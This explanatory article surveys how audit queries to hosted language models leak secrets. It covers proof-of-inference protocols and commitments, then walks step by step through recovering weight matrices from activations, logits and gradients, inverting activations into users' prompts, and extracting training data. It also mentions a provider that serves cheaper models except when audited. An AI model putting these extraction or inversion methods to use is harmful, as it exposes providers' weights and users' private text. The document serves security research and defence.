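# How repeated explanation and proof queries leak a model's secrets, and what rate limits, sampling and aggregation can do about it

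## What do explanation and proof queries disclose, and to whom?

Most people who use a large language model send text to a company's servers, which run the model and send text back. The model's weights and activations stay on the company's machines. Weights are the numbers set in training that determine how the model turns any input into an output, and activations are the numbers it computes while processing a particular input. Some outsiders need more than the reply. A researcher may ask why the model gave it (an explanation query), and a customer or regulator may ask for evidence that a stated model produced it (a proof query). They make these requests through an auditing interface, and the answers often contain activations. One answer may reveal little, but thousands are a problem because each adds to what the recipient already has.

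Proof queries exist because a reply is poor evidence of which model produced it. Liu (2026) notes in *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* that a customer who pays for a model with 70 billion weights cannot tell it from a substitute a tenth the size that happens to handle the same questions. The substitute is cheaper to run, so the provider has a motive to switch. Providers can also make honest mistakes. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that some vendors of the open model Kimi K2 scored only 61 to 72% similarity to a reference version on coarse statistics about its use of tools. It also cites a bug at Anthropic that put Thai or Chinese characters into replies to English prompts and went unnoticed for weeks. Outside evaluators have no way to confirm that the model they tested is the one the provider serves, according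 to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026).

### One audit, step by step

Suppose an auditor has tested and approved a model, and some months later wants to know whether a particular answer came from it. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure for checking this. The provider is the prover, which must show that it ran the model correctly, and the auditor is the verifier, which checks. At the end of training, the provider publishes a short digest of the weights. When the auditor later sends a question, the provider returns the answer and a digest of the execution trace, which is the full list of activations it computed along the way. The auditor then picks a random path through the network, the provider discloses the activations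 along it, and the auditor checks whether they are consistent with one another.

To see what "fit together" means, take a single neuron, the unit that holds one activation. A network arranges its neurons in layers, and each neuron computes its value from those in the layer before:

$$a_j = \phi\Big(\sum_i w_{ij}\, a_i\Big)$$

Here $a_j$ is the neuron's activation, the $a_i$ are the activations of the neurons that feed into it, and $w_{ij}$ is the weight on the connection from neuron $i$ to neuron $j$. The function $\phi$ applies a nonlinear change to the weighted sum. A common choice leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. If two neurons with activations 2 and 3 feed into a third through weights 0.5 and −0.2, the sum is 1.0 − 0.6, and the third neuron's activation is 0.4. If the provider had run a different model, with 0.1 in place of −0.2, it would have got 1.3,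 and an auditor checking against the committed weights would see that this is wrong. Language models add an operation called attention, which makes the activations at one token (a word or piece of a word) depend on those at earlier tokens, but weighted sums of this kind make up most of their arithmetic.

The same example shows how answers can leak the weights. Suppose the prover disclosed the three activations but not the two weights. The auditor would then have one equation, $0.4 = 2w_1 + 3w_2$, with two unknowns. The answer to a second query usually gives the auditor another equation, which is enough to solve for both weights.

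Disclosure is more direct in the procedure of Anchuri and colleagues. Their auditor holds only a digest of the weights but needs actual weights to do the check, so the prover must send those along with the activations. For Llama-2-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, one proof contains 3.14 megabytes of activations, or nearly 800,000 numbers at four bytes each. The weights and their supporting evidence double the size of the proof, to about 3.4 megabytes after compression. The whole model takes up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so a single proof exposes a small fraction of it. Anchuri and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs reveal information about the model and leave concealing it to future work.

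### Commitments and Merkle trees

The digests in this procedure are commitments, short strings that each fix a set of values without revealing them. An opening later discloses one of those values, with evidence that it matches the string. Without a commitment, the prover could wait to learn which activations the auditor wanted and then invent numbers that satisfy the formula.

The prover usually commits to the trace with a Merkle tree. It first hashes each value, or block of values, using a function that turns any data into a fixed-length string and is designed to stop anyone from finding two inputs with the same output. It then joins the strings in pairs and hashes each pair, repeating this until one string remains. This string, the root, is the commitment. With the widely used function SHA-256, it is 32 bytes long, however large the trace. To open one value, the prover sends it with the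 neighbouring hash at each level, and the verifier recomputes the path up to the root. For a million blocks, the prover sends 20 hashes.

Blocks that the prover never opens stay hidden only if nobody can guess their contents. An activation stored in 16 bits has 65,536 possible values, so anyone could hash them all and look for a match. A prover can prevent this by mixing a secret random string into each block or by hashing many activations together. Anchuri and colleagues hash a whole row at a time, mainly for speed, and a row in their Llama test has 4,096 entries. This makes guessing infeasible, but the prover must then reveal at least a whole row whenever it opens anything.

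The order of the steps matters as much as the mathematics. Liu describes a weakness in SVIP, an earlier scheme in which the verifier asks for a summary of the activations after the provider has replied. A dishonest provider can serve its users from a cheaper model and run the advertised one only when a verifier asks. If the provider must publish a root with every reply, it has to commit to a trace before it knows whether anyone will check.

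### What comes back

Audits of this kind return sampled openings. Other queries return different data, most of it derived from the same activations. Liu replaces raw activations with feature scores from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites an activation vector as a long list of scores, nearly all of them zero. Researchers can often match a feature to a recognisable pattern in the text. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) keeps only the largest activations and packs them into a short summary, or fingerprint, that a verifier can compare with its own computation.

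| Returned | What it consists of | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Feature scores | How strongly each feature is present at a token | The 32 strongest features per token at one layer, in Liu's protocol |
| Gradients | How much an output would change if an input or internal value changed slightly | One number for each input value |
| Activations | The raw vectors at one or more layers | About 262 kilobytes for 32 tokens at the last layer of Llama 3.1-8B |
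| Sampled openings | Randomly chosen parts of the trace, with evidence that they match a commitment | About 3.4 megabytes per proof, weights included, for Anchuri and colleagues |
| Fingerprints | A compressed summary of the activations | 258 bytes for 32 tokens, for Ong and colleagues |

Explanation and proof overlap more than their names suggest. Liu uses feature scores, a standard tool for explaining a model's behaviour, to establish which model ran. The size of a fingerprint is also a poor guide to its secrecy. Ong and colleagues shrank their fingerprints a thousandfold to save storage, but the fingerprints still contain real activations. Karvonen and colleagues compute each number in their fingerprint as a sum over the whole activation vector, with random multipliers. This mixes the values together, but its purpose was also to shorten the message.

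### Four secrets

The weights are the most obvious thing to protect, since they are the product. Model extraction is the recovery of the weights, or a close working copy of them, from answers to queries. FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, gives commercial and national-security reasons for keeping weights secret.

A provider may also have hidden prompts, instructions that it places ahead of the user's text and does not show, and an audit can conflict with keeping them secret. Ong and colleagues list an undisclosed prompt among the alterations that a customer should be able to detect. Their fingerprints can detect changed prompts only because the activations depend on the prompt. Their verifier reruns the model on the full input, so a provider with a legitimate but confidential prompt must either share it with the verifier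 or fail the test.

These queries can also disclose users' own text. Inversion, which means reconstructing an input from its activations, matters a great deal when an auditor samples real traffic, though it hardly matters when the auditor sends only questions it wrote itself. *AViD Workshop 2026* describes a workshop where one topic was how to log inputs and outputs securely, so that a checker can later pick some and recompute them. A checker who recomputes a conversation has to read it, and one who receives only its activations may be able to reconstruct part of it.

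The last secret is the training data. Membership inference means deciding whether a given record was in a data set, usually the one that trained the model. An auditor looking for unlicensed books and an intruder looking for a patient's medical record both ask this kind of question, but only the auditor should get an answer. In one scenario from Anchuri and colleagues, a provider gets certification for a model trained only on properly licensed data, then serves a better model trained on material it had no right to use.

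These secrets belong to different people. A provider can choose to share its own weights or prompts with an auditor it trusts, but it doesn't have the same freedom to share its users' conversations or records about people who never dealt with it.

### Who receives the answer

A public client can be anyone with an account, so a provider should expect whatever it discloses to one client to reach everybody. Some clients are competitors. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of drawing more than 16 million exchanges from its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Their technique was distillation, training one model on another's outputs. They collected replies because Claude's public interface gave them no activations. But according to Anthropic, Moonshot later tried to reconstruct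 Claude's reasoning traces, so competitors are already interested in more than the final answer.

A vetted auditor is known to the provider, has signed a contract and has something to lose. The provider can grant it deeper access and forbid it to keep or share what it sees, though the contract does not stop someone from breaking into the auditor's computers. Vetting also lets a provider that recognises the auditor's queries behave well for those queries and not for others. To address this, the protocol in *IMMACULATE* (2026) has the auditor send its query as an ordinary client would, so at that point the provider cannot tell an honest auditor from a competitor posing as a client. The auditor reveals its identity only after it receives the reply. By then the provider has committed to its logits, the scores from which the model chose each token, and is accountable for them.

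Recipients can also pool their answers. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Chinese AI Firms Used 16 Million Claude Queries to Copy* (2026) quotes Anthropic on one proxy network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed its traffic with unrelated customers' requests. A limit of 100 queries a day per account would still have allowed such a network more than 2 million queries a day. Auditors who share their answers gain the same advantage, whatever their motives.

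For the model's secrecy, all of this matters less than whether the recipient already holds the weights. In the schemes of Ong and colleagues and of Karvonen and colleagues, the verifier holds them and runs a trusted copy of the model on the same text to compare results. Anyone with the weights can compute the activations for any known input, apart from small rounding differences between machines, so an honest provider's activations teach them nothing new about the weights or the training data. The activations may still reveal text that the recipient does not know, such as a hidden prompt. Recipients normally have the weights of open-weight models, which anyone can download. With a closed model, the verifier typically has only a commitment, and every activation gives it new information. Private modifications of open models fall in between, because the recipient knows the original and can learn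 about the changes.

### Evidence and leakage

Providers can disclose less in several ways. A rate limit caps the number of queries per unit of time, and a query budget caps the total number the provider will ever answer for a recipient. Sampled disclosure reveals a random part of the trace, or the traces of a random selection of queries. Aggregation releases a statistic over many activations, such as their mean, instead of the individual values.

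All of them also deprive the auditor of some evidence, because the detail that makes a disclosure useful to an auditor often also leaks secrets. Karvonen and colleagues measured how much evidence activations contain by trying to detect a provider that had secretly stored a model's weights at 4-bit precision, a common way to save money. Near-perfect detection took about 300 tokens when they used only output tokens and both sides shared the same random seed. It took two tokens with activation fingerprints. An activation vector contains far more information than a word about the exact computation behind it, and a thief can use that information just as an auditor can.

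The activations that are most useful to an auditor may also be the most sensitive for the provider. Anchuri and colleagues compared Llama-2-7B with the version that its developer had trained further for conversation. The two models' activations barely differed in the first of the network's 32 blocks, but the average gap was about 20 times as large in the last. An auditor could therefore tell the models apart most easily near the output. If the extra training were a trade secret, the provider would want to withhold those same activations. Unlike the other defences, zero-knowledge proofs are an attempt to avoid this conflict, because they convince a verifier of a statement and reveal nothing else. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) reports a working prototype.

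## How do repeated disclosures reveal a model's weights?

A layer computes all its weighted sums by multiplying a vector of activations by a matrix of weights. Someone who collects enough of the vectors before and after this multiplication, even without intending an attack, can solve for the whole matrix, just as two answers were enough to solve for one neuron's two weights.

### Solving for a matrix

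Write the multiplication as $y = Wx$, where $x$ is the vector of activations entering a layer, $y$ is the vector that comes out, and $W$ is the matrix of weights. Take a layer with two inputs and two outputs, whose secret matrix is

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 0 & 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

On the input (1, 0) the layer returns (2, 0), which is the first column of $W$. On the input (1, 1) it returns (3, 3), the sum of the two columns. Subtracting the first answer from the second leaves (1, 3), the second column, so two pairs reveal all four weights.

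Each pair supplied two equations, one per output. In general, a layer with $d$ inputs takes $d$ pairs, provided that the inputs are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. (After (1, 0), the input (2, 0) would have been useless, because its answer had to be (4, 0).) If the observer lines up the inputs as the columns of a matrix $X$ and the outputs as the columns of $Y$, then

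$$W = YX^{-1}$$

A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 16.8 million weights, but 4,096 input-output pairs are enough to recover them, since each pair gives 4,096 equations. A language model applies the same matrix at every token, so one prompt of 4,096 tokens could in principle reveal the whole matrix if the provider disclosed the layer's input and output activations at every position. At two bytes per number, that disclosure would take up about 67 megabytes, twice the size of the matrix. If the provider disclosed the full execution trace, the same prompt would reveal every matrix in the model with 4,096 inputs. The widest layer in Llama-2-7B has 11,008 inputs and would take three such prompts.

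The text must vary, because in a model like Llama a repeated word enters the first layer with the same activations each time and so adds no new equation there. Otherwise, the attack works with ordinary text, which makes it hard to distinguish from an honest audit. The activations that a prover opens at random supply equations of the same kind, but fewer at a time.

### What gets in the way

A provider might apply a nonlinear function to activations before disclosing them. With ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, a positive output still gives an exact equation, but a zero shows only that the weighted sum was not positive. If a neuron is active half the time, the observer needs about twice as many pairs. Normalisation, which rescales a vector to a standard length, hides the original length, which removes one equation from each pair. In exact arithmetic, one extra pair makes up for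 this and leaves only the overall scale of $W$ unknown.

The provider could also withhold all the intermediate values in a larger block. Shi and Fu (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation*, tested this on the feed-forward blocks of Qwen, Llama and Gemma models. Such a block multiplies its input by two matrices separately, applies a nonlinear function to one result, multiplies the two results entry by entry, and multiplies the product by a third matrix. They sent chosen vectors directly into isolated blocks and read only the outputs. They changed the input slightly to measure how the output curved, which gave them candidate directions for the hidden weights. They then compared the outputs for $x$ and $-x$ to work out sizes and signs.

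When the blocks computed at high precision, the copies of six Qwen layers had median errors below one part in 100,000. At lower precisions, including the 16-bit formats common in practice, median errors were between 0.3% and 4.6%, and no copy matched every stored weight. An ordinary customer can't run this attack, because it requires direct access to the block. Shi and Fu say it is still an unsolved problem to work out the block's responses from a model's final outputs. But some research interfaces might let users overwrite activations to study the effect, which would remove much of this obstacle.

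Rounding and deliberate noise cause a different problem: the equations no longer agree exactly. The standard remedy is least squares, which picks the matrix with the smallest total squared mismatch over all $n$ pairs:

$$\hat{W} = \arg\min_W \sum_{t=1}^{n} \lVert y_t - Wx_t \rVert^2 = YX^\top (XX^\top)^{-1}$$

Suppose each disclosed output carries an independent random error with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the inputs vary along some direction with standard deviation $s$. The typical error in the recovered weights along that direction is then about

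$$\frac{\sigma}{s\sqrt{n}}$$

Using four times as many input-output pairs halves the error in the estimated weights, provided the errors in different pairs are independent. Repeating a query that always rounds the same way therefore doesn't improve the estimate. Averaging also removes only part of the effect of errors in the disclosed inputs.

The $s$ in the formula matters because activations vary much more in some directions than in others. A direction with a hundredth of the variation needs 10,000 times as many pairs for the same accuracy. If the activations don't vary at all in a direction, ordinary queries can't reveal the weights for it, but a thief doesn't need those weights because they don't affect ordinary outputs. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, found a mild case of this in GPT-2 Small, an early open model. Its final activation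 vectors have 768 entries but occupied only 757 directions at the default precision. The missing directions appeared at higher precision, with far less variation than the rest.

### The attack on two small language models

In *On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) used disclosed activations to recover weights of Pythia-70m and GPT-2. They studied encrypted inference, in which the client hides its text from the server and the server hides its weights from the client. Nonlinear functions are very slow to compute under encryption, so some systems send the activations to the client, which computes those functions unencrypted. To protect the weights, the server first shuffles the entries of each activation vector into a new random order.

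Li and colleagues got around the shuffling by sending the same prompt repeatedly. The encryption protocol's rounding changed the activations only very slightly each time, so the attackers could match the vectors' entries by value. At the system's default precision, they correctly matched 2,046 of 2,048 entries in one layer. They then only had to solve a linear system to recover the weights. The order of the neurons remained unknown, but a network works the same in any order as long as neighbouring layers agree on it.

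In theory the attack needs about as many queries as the widest layer has inputs. Li and colleagues used 16 times that number, or 32,768 for Pythia-70m and about 49,000 for GPT-2, at an estimated cost of less than a dollar. They needed the extra queries because the vectors barely vary, which is the case where $s$ is small. The recovered weights were close to the originals, but the remaining errors raised GPT-2's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 21.11 to 47.92. At most six minutes of further training brought it back to 21.15.

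The task would be easier for someone who received unshuffled activations from varied text, since nothing would force the vectors to be alike. But Li and colleagues found that accuracy falls as models grow, and both models they targeted are far smaller than commercial ones.

### Extraction from output scores

A provider that discloses no internal activations can still reveal its last layer through the model's outputs. At each step, a final matrix converts an activation vector of width $h$ into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary. The width is usually a few thousand, while the vocabulary may have 100,000 tokens. If $g(p)$ is the final activation vector for a prompt $p$, the logits are

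$$z = W g(p)$$

Every logit vector is therefore a weighted sum of the same $h$ columns of $W$. If a model has a width of two and a vocabulary of five tokens, any two independent logit vectors can be combined to produce every other one. In a model with a width of 2,048, this takes 2,048 independent vectors. An observer can find the width by collecting vectors until new ones stop adding new directions, then counting the directions. Rounding prevents an exact count, so in practice attackers look for a sharp drop in the singular values, which measure how much the collection varies along each direction.

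The same collection gives the final matrix, with one ambiguity. For any invertible matrix $G$,

$$W g(p) = (WG)\,(G^{-1}g(p))$$

so nobody can tell $W$ from $WG$ by looking at outputs alone. An auditor who also receives the final activations has both sides of the multiplication and can solve for $W$ itself.

In early 2024 Carlini and colleagues used this method on five OpenAI models, with the company's permission. OpenAI's interface returned log-probabilities, a rescaled form of the logits, for only the five most likely tokens, but it let customers add a bias to tokens they chose. The researchers used this bias to push four tokens at a time into the top five, alongside a fixed reference token, and so recovered all the logits relative to that reference. OpenAI confirmed that the widths they found were correct and asked them not to publish those of its gpt-3.5-turbo models.

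In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) found the same weakness at the same time. They collected nearly 6,000 output vectors from gpt-3.5-turbo, and the singular values dropped between positions 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed that the model's true width was 4,096, because designers usually choose powers of two and corrupted outputs would inflate the count.

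OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. Finlayson and colleagues thought providers might prefer to keep the access, because it helps customers check what they are getting. The set of possible logit vectors identifies the final matrix, so a customer can notice when a provider replaces the model. If the logits change but still fit the old set, a new hidden prompt or a partial update is more likely.

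A year later, in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, the same three researchers (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) estimated the cost of removing most of the ambiguity. Models normalise their final activations, which puts those activations on a sphere. The final matrix stretches this sphere into an ellipsoid, and anyone who can fit the ellipsoid learns the matrix up to a rotation. But an ellipsoid in $h$ dimensions has $h(h+3)/2$ unknowns, so a model with a width of 4,096 requires about 8.4 million outputs. The last column below gives their estimates at September 2025 prices, next to the costs that Carlini and colleagues reported in 2024.

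| OpenAI model | Width | Finding the width | Final matrix, up to an invertible transformation | Outputs for the ellipsoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 | no estimate |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 | no estimate |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) | about $1,060 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | unpublished | $200 to $800, depending on version | $2,000 to $8,000 (estimate) | about $151,000 |

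Fitting the ellipsoid is harder still. Finlayson and colleagues used a method whose computing time grows with the sixth power of the width, and they extrapolate that it would take thousands of years for a typical model with 70 billion weights. They demonstrated it on a model with one million weights and a width of 64. *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (2026) cites a better theoretical running time, but the number of queries needed through a typical interface still grows with the cube of the width.

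Public access to output scores has also shrunk. In 2025 OpenAI was the only major commercial provider still returning log-probabilities, and only for a handful of models. In a university lecture, *Accountability and Forensics in the Era of Closed Language Models*, Finlayson (2026) describes a deployed model's output as text and "maybe logprobs". This attack is now largely unavailable to ordinary customers. An auditing interface that returned full logit vectors would make it possible again, with far fewer queries. In 2024 an attacker needed about 25,000 queries to assemble one full vector for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, and such an interface would return it in one.

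### Why gradients reveal more than outputs

Explanation queries often return gradients, which measure how sensitive an output is to each input value. For a linear model, $f(x) = w \cdot x$, the gradient is $w$, so one explanation discloses every weight. An attacker who sees only outputs needs at least one query per weight, and *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) gives a typical range of one to four queries per weight.

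Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, extended this to networks with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons. With $h$ hidden neurons (here $h$ counts neurons and is no longer the width of a language model), such a network computes

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{h} w_i \max(A_i \cdot x,\, 0)$$

where $A_i$ holds the weights entering neuron $i$ and $w_i$ is the weight leaving it. The gradient is the sum of $w_i A_i$ over the neurons that are active at $x$. As the input moves along a straight line, the gradient stays constant until some neuron switches on or off. Then it jumps by exactly that neuron's $w_i A_i$, with a plus or minus sign. The attacker picks a random line, finds each jump by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it, and reads off the neurons one at a time. A further $2h$ output queries settle the signs.

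Milli and colleagues proved that this succeeds with probability at least $1 - \delta$ after

$$O\!\left(h \log \frac{h}{\delta}\right)$$

queries, where the $O$ means "up to a constant factor". The proof assumes that the vectors $A_i$ are linearly independent. The number of inputs, $d$, does not appear in the bound, because each gradient already contains $d$ numbers. With outputs alone, the attacker gets one number per query and needs on the order of $dh$ queries. A network with 784 inputs and 100 hidden neurons has 78,500 weights, and 100 gradients contain 78,400 numbers.

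Attackers without gradients can estimate them by slightly changing each input value and measuring how the output changes. This works on image models but not on language models, whose inputs are whole tokens that cannot be changed slightly. Carlini and colleagues give this as one reason older extraction methods do not carry over to language models. A provider that returns a language model's gradients therefore gives attackers information they could not easily get otherwise.

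The proof covers only two-layer ReLU networks. Current language models mostly use smooth activation functions, whose gradients have no sudden jumps to search for. *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks* (2026) instead uses second derivatives, which measure how the gradient changes, to recover the directions of first-layer weights in a feed-forward block, so smoothness alone offers little protection.

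### Exact recovery and imitation

Extraction can mean exact recovery or imitation. Exact recovery means finding the weights themselves, apart from harmless differences such as the order of the neurons. Imitation means training a new model to behave like the target, and the new model can have entirely different weights or even a different design. *Extraction meets Distillation* (2026) points out that agreement between two models' predictions does not show that anyone has recovered the weights. It calls its own experiments assisted because several steps used gradients, hidden activations and some of the true weights. An ordinary customer would have none of these, but an auditor might well have the gradients and activations.

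Besides their proof, Milli and colleagues ran the best-known experiments with explanations, in which they trained copies to imitate a target by matching both its outputs and its gradients. For a small network that reads handwritten digits, the copy reached 95% accuracy after 10 gradient queries, compared with 1,000 queries for outputs alone. On two larger image networks, using gradients reduced the number of queries about tenfold. Averaging each gradient over several noisy versions of the input, a common way to make explanations easier to read, made practically no difference.

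Quan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2022), in *On the amplification of security and privacy risks by post-hoc explanations*, compared six kinds of explanation and also found that explanations greatly reduced the number of queries needed to train a copy. The reduction was greater for explanations with larger numerical values. Their headline figure, a tenfold reduction, is for a different attack, which searches for inputs that fool the model. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, in *AUTOLYCUS*, trained copies using LIME and SHAP, two popular methods that score how much each input feature mattered. They reached similar accuracy to earlier attacks with far fewer queries, but their targets were simple models such as decision trees and logistic regression.

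Many thieves need only an imitation of the model. The distillation campaigns that Anthropic described worked from text alone. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025) gives an algorithm that learns to generate text like the target's from approximate logits, assuming that a large table of the model's logits has low-rank structure. Exact weights are more useful to someone who wants to study the model's internals, because that person can then compute activations and gradients for any input without querying the provider again. Inexact weights can be useful too, since the damaged copy of GPT-2 became nearly as good as the original after a few minutes of training.

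Exact recovery of a whole network from its outputs alone has so far worked only on small networks. In *Navigating the Deep*, Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2025) extracted almost all the weights of ReLU networks with eight hidden layers of eight neurons each, while earlier attacks had rarely got past the third layer. Their attack assumed that the attacker knew the architecture, could submit any numerical input and received outputs computed in 64-bit arithmetic. Commercial language models normally provide none of these conditions. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026) studies how to recover attention weights from outputs, but in a simplified setting that it describes as having no immediate implications.

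Much of the difficulty in recovering a model's weights comes from its depth. Liu and colleagues had to recover each layer before starting on the next, and to separate its effects from those of the layers behind it. An execution trace contains the input and output of every layer, so an attacker who has one can solve for each matrix separately.

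## Can activations be turned back into the text that produced them?

Someone who has a model's weights and the activations a text produced can often recover the text, and a single disclosure may be enough. Activations can also be used to solve for the weights if the text is known.

An audit puts both users' conversations and hidden prompts at risk. *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Dong, Meng and colleagues, 2025) includes a safety auditor among the possible attackers. This auditor is allowed to study activations, which help detect factual errors and attempts to bypass safeguards, but secretly keeps a copy and reconstructs the text later.

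Attackers can also recover part of a prompt from ordinary replies, though they do far better when they can see activations. In *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion*, Ye, Hu and colleagues (2025) retested an earlier method that uses only replies. It recovered 4% of users' prompts word for word from one reply each. It recovered none of the hidden prompts (system prompts), even with several replies.

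### Do different texts produce different activations?

Exact recovery would be impossible if many prompts led to the same activations. That seems plausible for transformers, the networks behind most current language models, because they rescale vectors and blend information from many tokens. But Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that such collisions almost never happen. Write $r(s;\theta)$ for the final activation vector at the last token of prompt $s$, in a model with weights $\theta$. Then, with probability one over the random starting weights,

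$$s \neq s' \;\Rightarrow\; r(s;\theta) \neq r(s';\theta)$$

and this remains true after any finite number of ordinary training steps. A function with this property is called injective.

The proof treats the squared distance between two different prompts' vectors as a function of the weights. Because the network consists of very smooth operations, this function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with no volume, just as a curve in a plane has no area. It can't be zero everywhere, because it is easy to construct weights that give the two prompts different vectors. Random starting weights therefore fall outside the zero set with probability one, and Nikolaou and colleagues show that training does not move them into it. Someone could still deliberately build a model in which different prompts share a vector, for example by giving two tokens identical starting vectors.

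The theorem assumes exact real numbers, as *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes in extending it to a model's output probabilities. Computers, however, store rounded numbers. At 16 bits each, a vector of 4,096 numbers holds 65,536 bits, while specifying one token from a vocabulary of 128,000 takes about 17 bits. There are therefore more possible 4,000-token prompts than possible vectors, so some prompts must share a vector. Most of those prompts are gibberish, though, and collisions between real texts seem to be very rare. Nikolaou and colleagues compared every pair among 100,000 real prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no collisions in any model they tested.

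### Searching for the matching input

An attacker can search for an input whose activations match the disclosed ones. This requires only the model's weights up to the layer they came from, and the attacker doesn't have to contact the provider.

An attacker can recover a prompt from its activations one token at a time. In these models, the activations at each position depend only on the token there and the tokens before it. The attacker runs every possible first token through the model, keeps the one whose activations match at position one, and then does the same for the second token with the first in place. For a prompt of $T$ tokens and a vocabulary of $V$, this takes at most $T \times V$ trials instead of $V^T$. Nikolaou and colleagues used gradients to try the most likely tokens first. Given one layer's activations at every position, their algorithm, SIPIT, recovered all 100 test prompts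 from GPT-2 Small exactly. Each 20-token prompt took 28 seconds on average, compared with more than an hour when they tried tokens in random order.

The other way is to search for the whole prompt at once. A model first turns each token into a vector, its embedding, by looking it up in a table. The attacker starts with arbitrary vectors in place of the embeddings, runs them through the layers, and uses gradients to adjust them so that the result moves closer to the disclosed activations. After a few thousand rounds, the attacker replaces each vector with the nearest entry in the table and reads off the tokens.

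*What Does the Server See?* (Fan and Wang, 2026) tested this approach on split inference, in which a user's device runs the first few layers and sends the activations to a server that runs the rest. The paper's attack, ActInv, used the activations after the fifth block of layers. On general questions and patients' messages to doctors, more than 99.7% of the tokens it returned were correct for all six Qwen3 models (0.6 to 30 billion weights). For four Falcon3 models, the figure was between 95% and 99.3%. Reconstructing a prompt from Qwen3-8B's activations took about seven minutes on one consumer graphics card.

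Deeper layers are harder to invert in this way. In Dong and colleagues' basic attack, Embedding Recovery, the gradients grew to around $10^{12}$ by layer 8, which made the search unstable. Their second attack, Token Basis Selection, builds each embedding from a fixed set of basis vectors and limits how large the result can get. In Llama-3-8B, it has to find about 4,000 values per position, while a search that scores every token in the vocabulary has to find more than 120,000.

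Dong and colleagues used this second attack to recover long prompts from the activations at layer 16 of Llama-3-8B's 32 layers. They tested the 25 longest prompts from each of four collections and scored the results with F1, which reaches 100 only if the attack finds every original token and adds no wrong ones. The best settings scored 97.9 and 96.7 on two medical collections, and 92.1 and 94.5 on two collections of coding problems. A medical prompt of 4,112 tokens scored 86.9. The attack recovered none of these long prompts perfectly, but the errors were often minor, such as "boyfriend" for "friend". It recovered at least half of the long coding prompts exactly from Qwen2.5-Coder, a model of similar size. It also worked on a model with 70 billion weights, where it took seven times as long and used ten times as much memory.

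An attacker with the weights can also check the result by running the recovered text through the model and comparing activations. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, tested this on the last layer of GPT-2 Small. For prompts of 10 tokens, the total mismatch between activations was about ten orders of magnitude smaller after a perfect recovery than after one with an error. Their attack recovered 66.9% of prompts exactly, and 97.5% when it ran for longer and tested up to 10,000 nearby tokens at each position instead of 2,000. Most of the errors were in common words such as "the" and "of", whose embeddings lie close together. The attack rarely got names, technical terms or digits wrong, and those are often the sensitive part of a message.

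### Training a decoder

An attacker without the weights can train a second model, a decoder, to translate activations into text. This takes three steps:

1. Collect texts similar to the ones the victim is likely to write.
2. Run them through the target model, or a close relative of it, and record the activations.
3. Train the decoder to produce each text from its activations, then give it the disclosed ones.

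The attacker therefore needs either query access that returns activations or a similar model to run locally. An auditing interface may provide that access, since it returns activations for texts the auditor chooses.

Dong and colleagues trained a decoder to reconstruct prompts from Llama-3.1-8B's activations. On short prompts similar to its training data, it recovered 61% exactly and had an F1 score of 96.9, better than their search attacks, which had full access to the model's weights. For longer prompts, they trained it on fewer than 10,000 general examples. Its F1 score was then about 82 on prompts of around 1,000 tokens, but it produced nothing meaningful for coding problems, which were too different from its training data. It tended to leave out whole sentences, whereas the search attacks usually got individual tokens wrong.

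Dong and colleagues' fourth attack is for a target that someone has adapted from a public model. The attacker first identifies the public model from the target's activations, which Dong and colleagues could do almost perfectly. The attacker then trains a copy of the public model to imitate those activations and uses the copy to search for the text. This attack worked much less well. Its best F1 scores on mental health questions were 43 for a medical version of Llama-3-8B and 31 for Llama-3.1-8B.

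A trained decoder is less affected by changes to the model. In *Stealing Training Data from Large Language Models in Decentralized Training*, Dai, Lu and Zhou (2025) studied a setting in which several parties train a model together, each running some of its layers. They assumed that the third of six parties was dishonest. This party sees the activations for the others' private text but not the earlier layers' current weights. It runs Wikipedia articles through the public version of the model, trains a decoder on the resulting activations, and then applies the decoder to the activations it receives. This works because further training hardly changes the activations in early layers.

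The private text in one test contained made-up personal details, and Dai and colleagues counted only exact recoveries:

| Model under training | Email addresses | Phone numbers | Birthdays | Bitcoin addresses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 55% | 25% | 100% | 22% |
| Bloom-7B1 | 62% | 42% | 99% | 4% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 42% | 16% | 95% | 3% |

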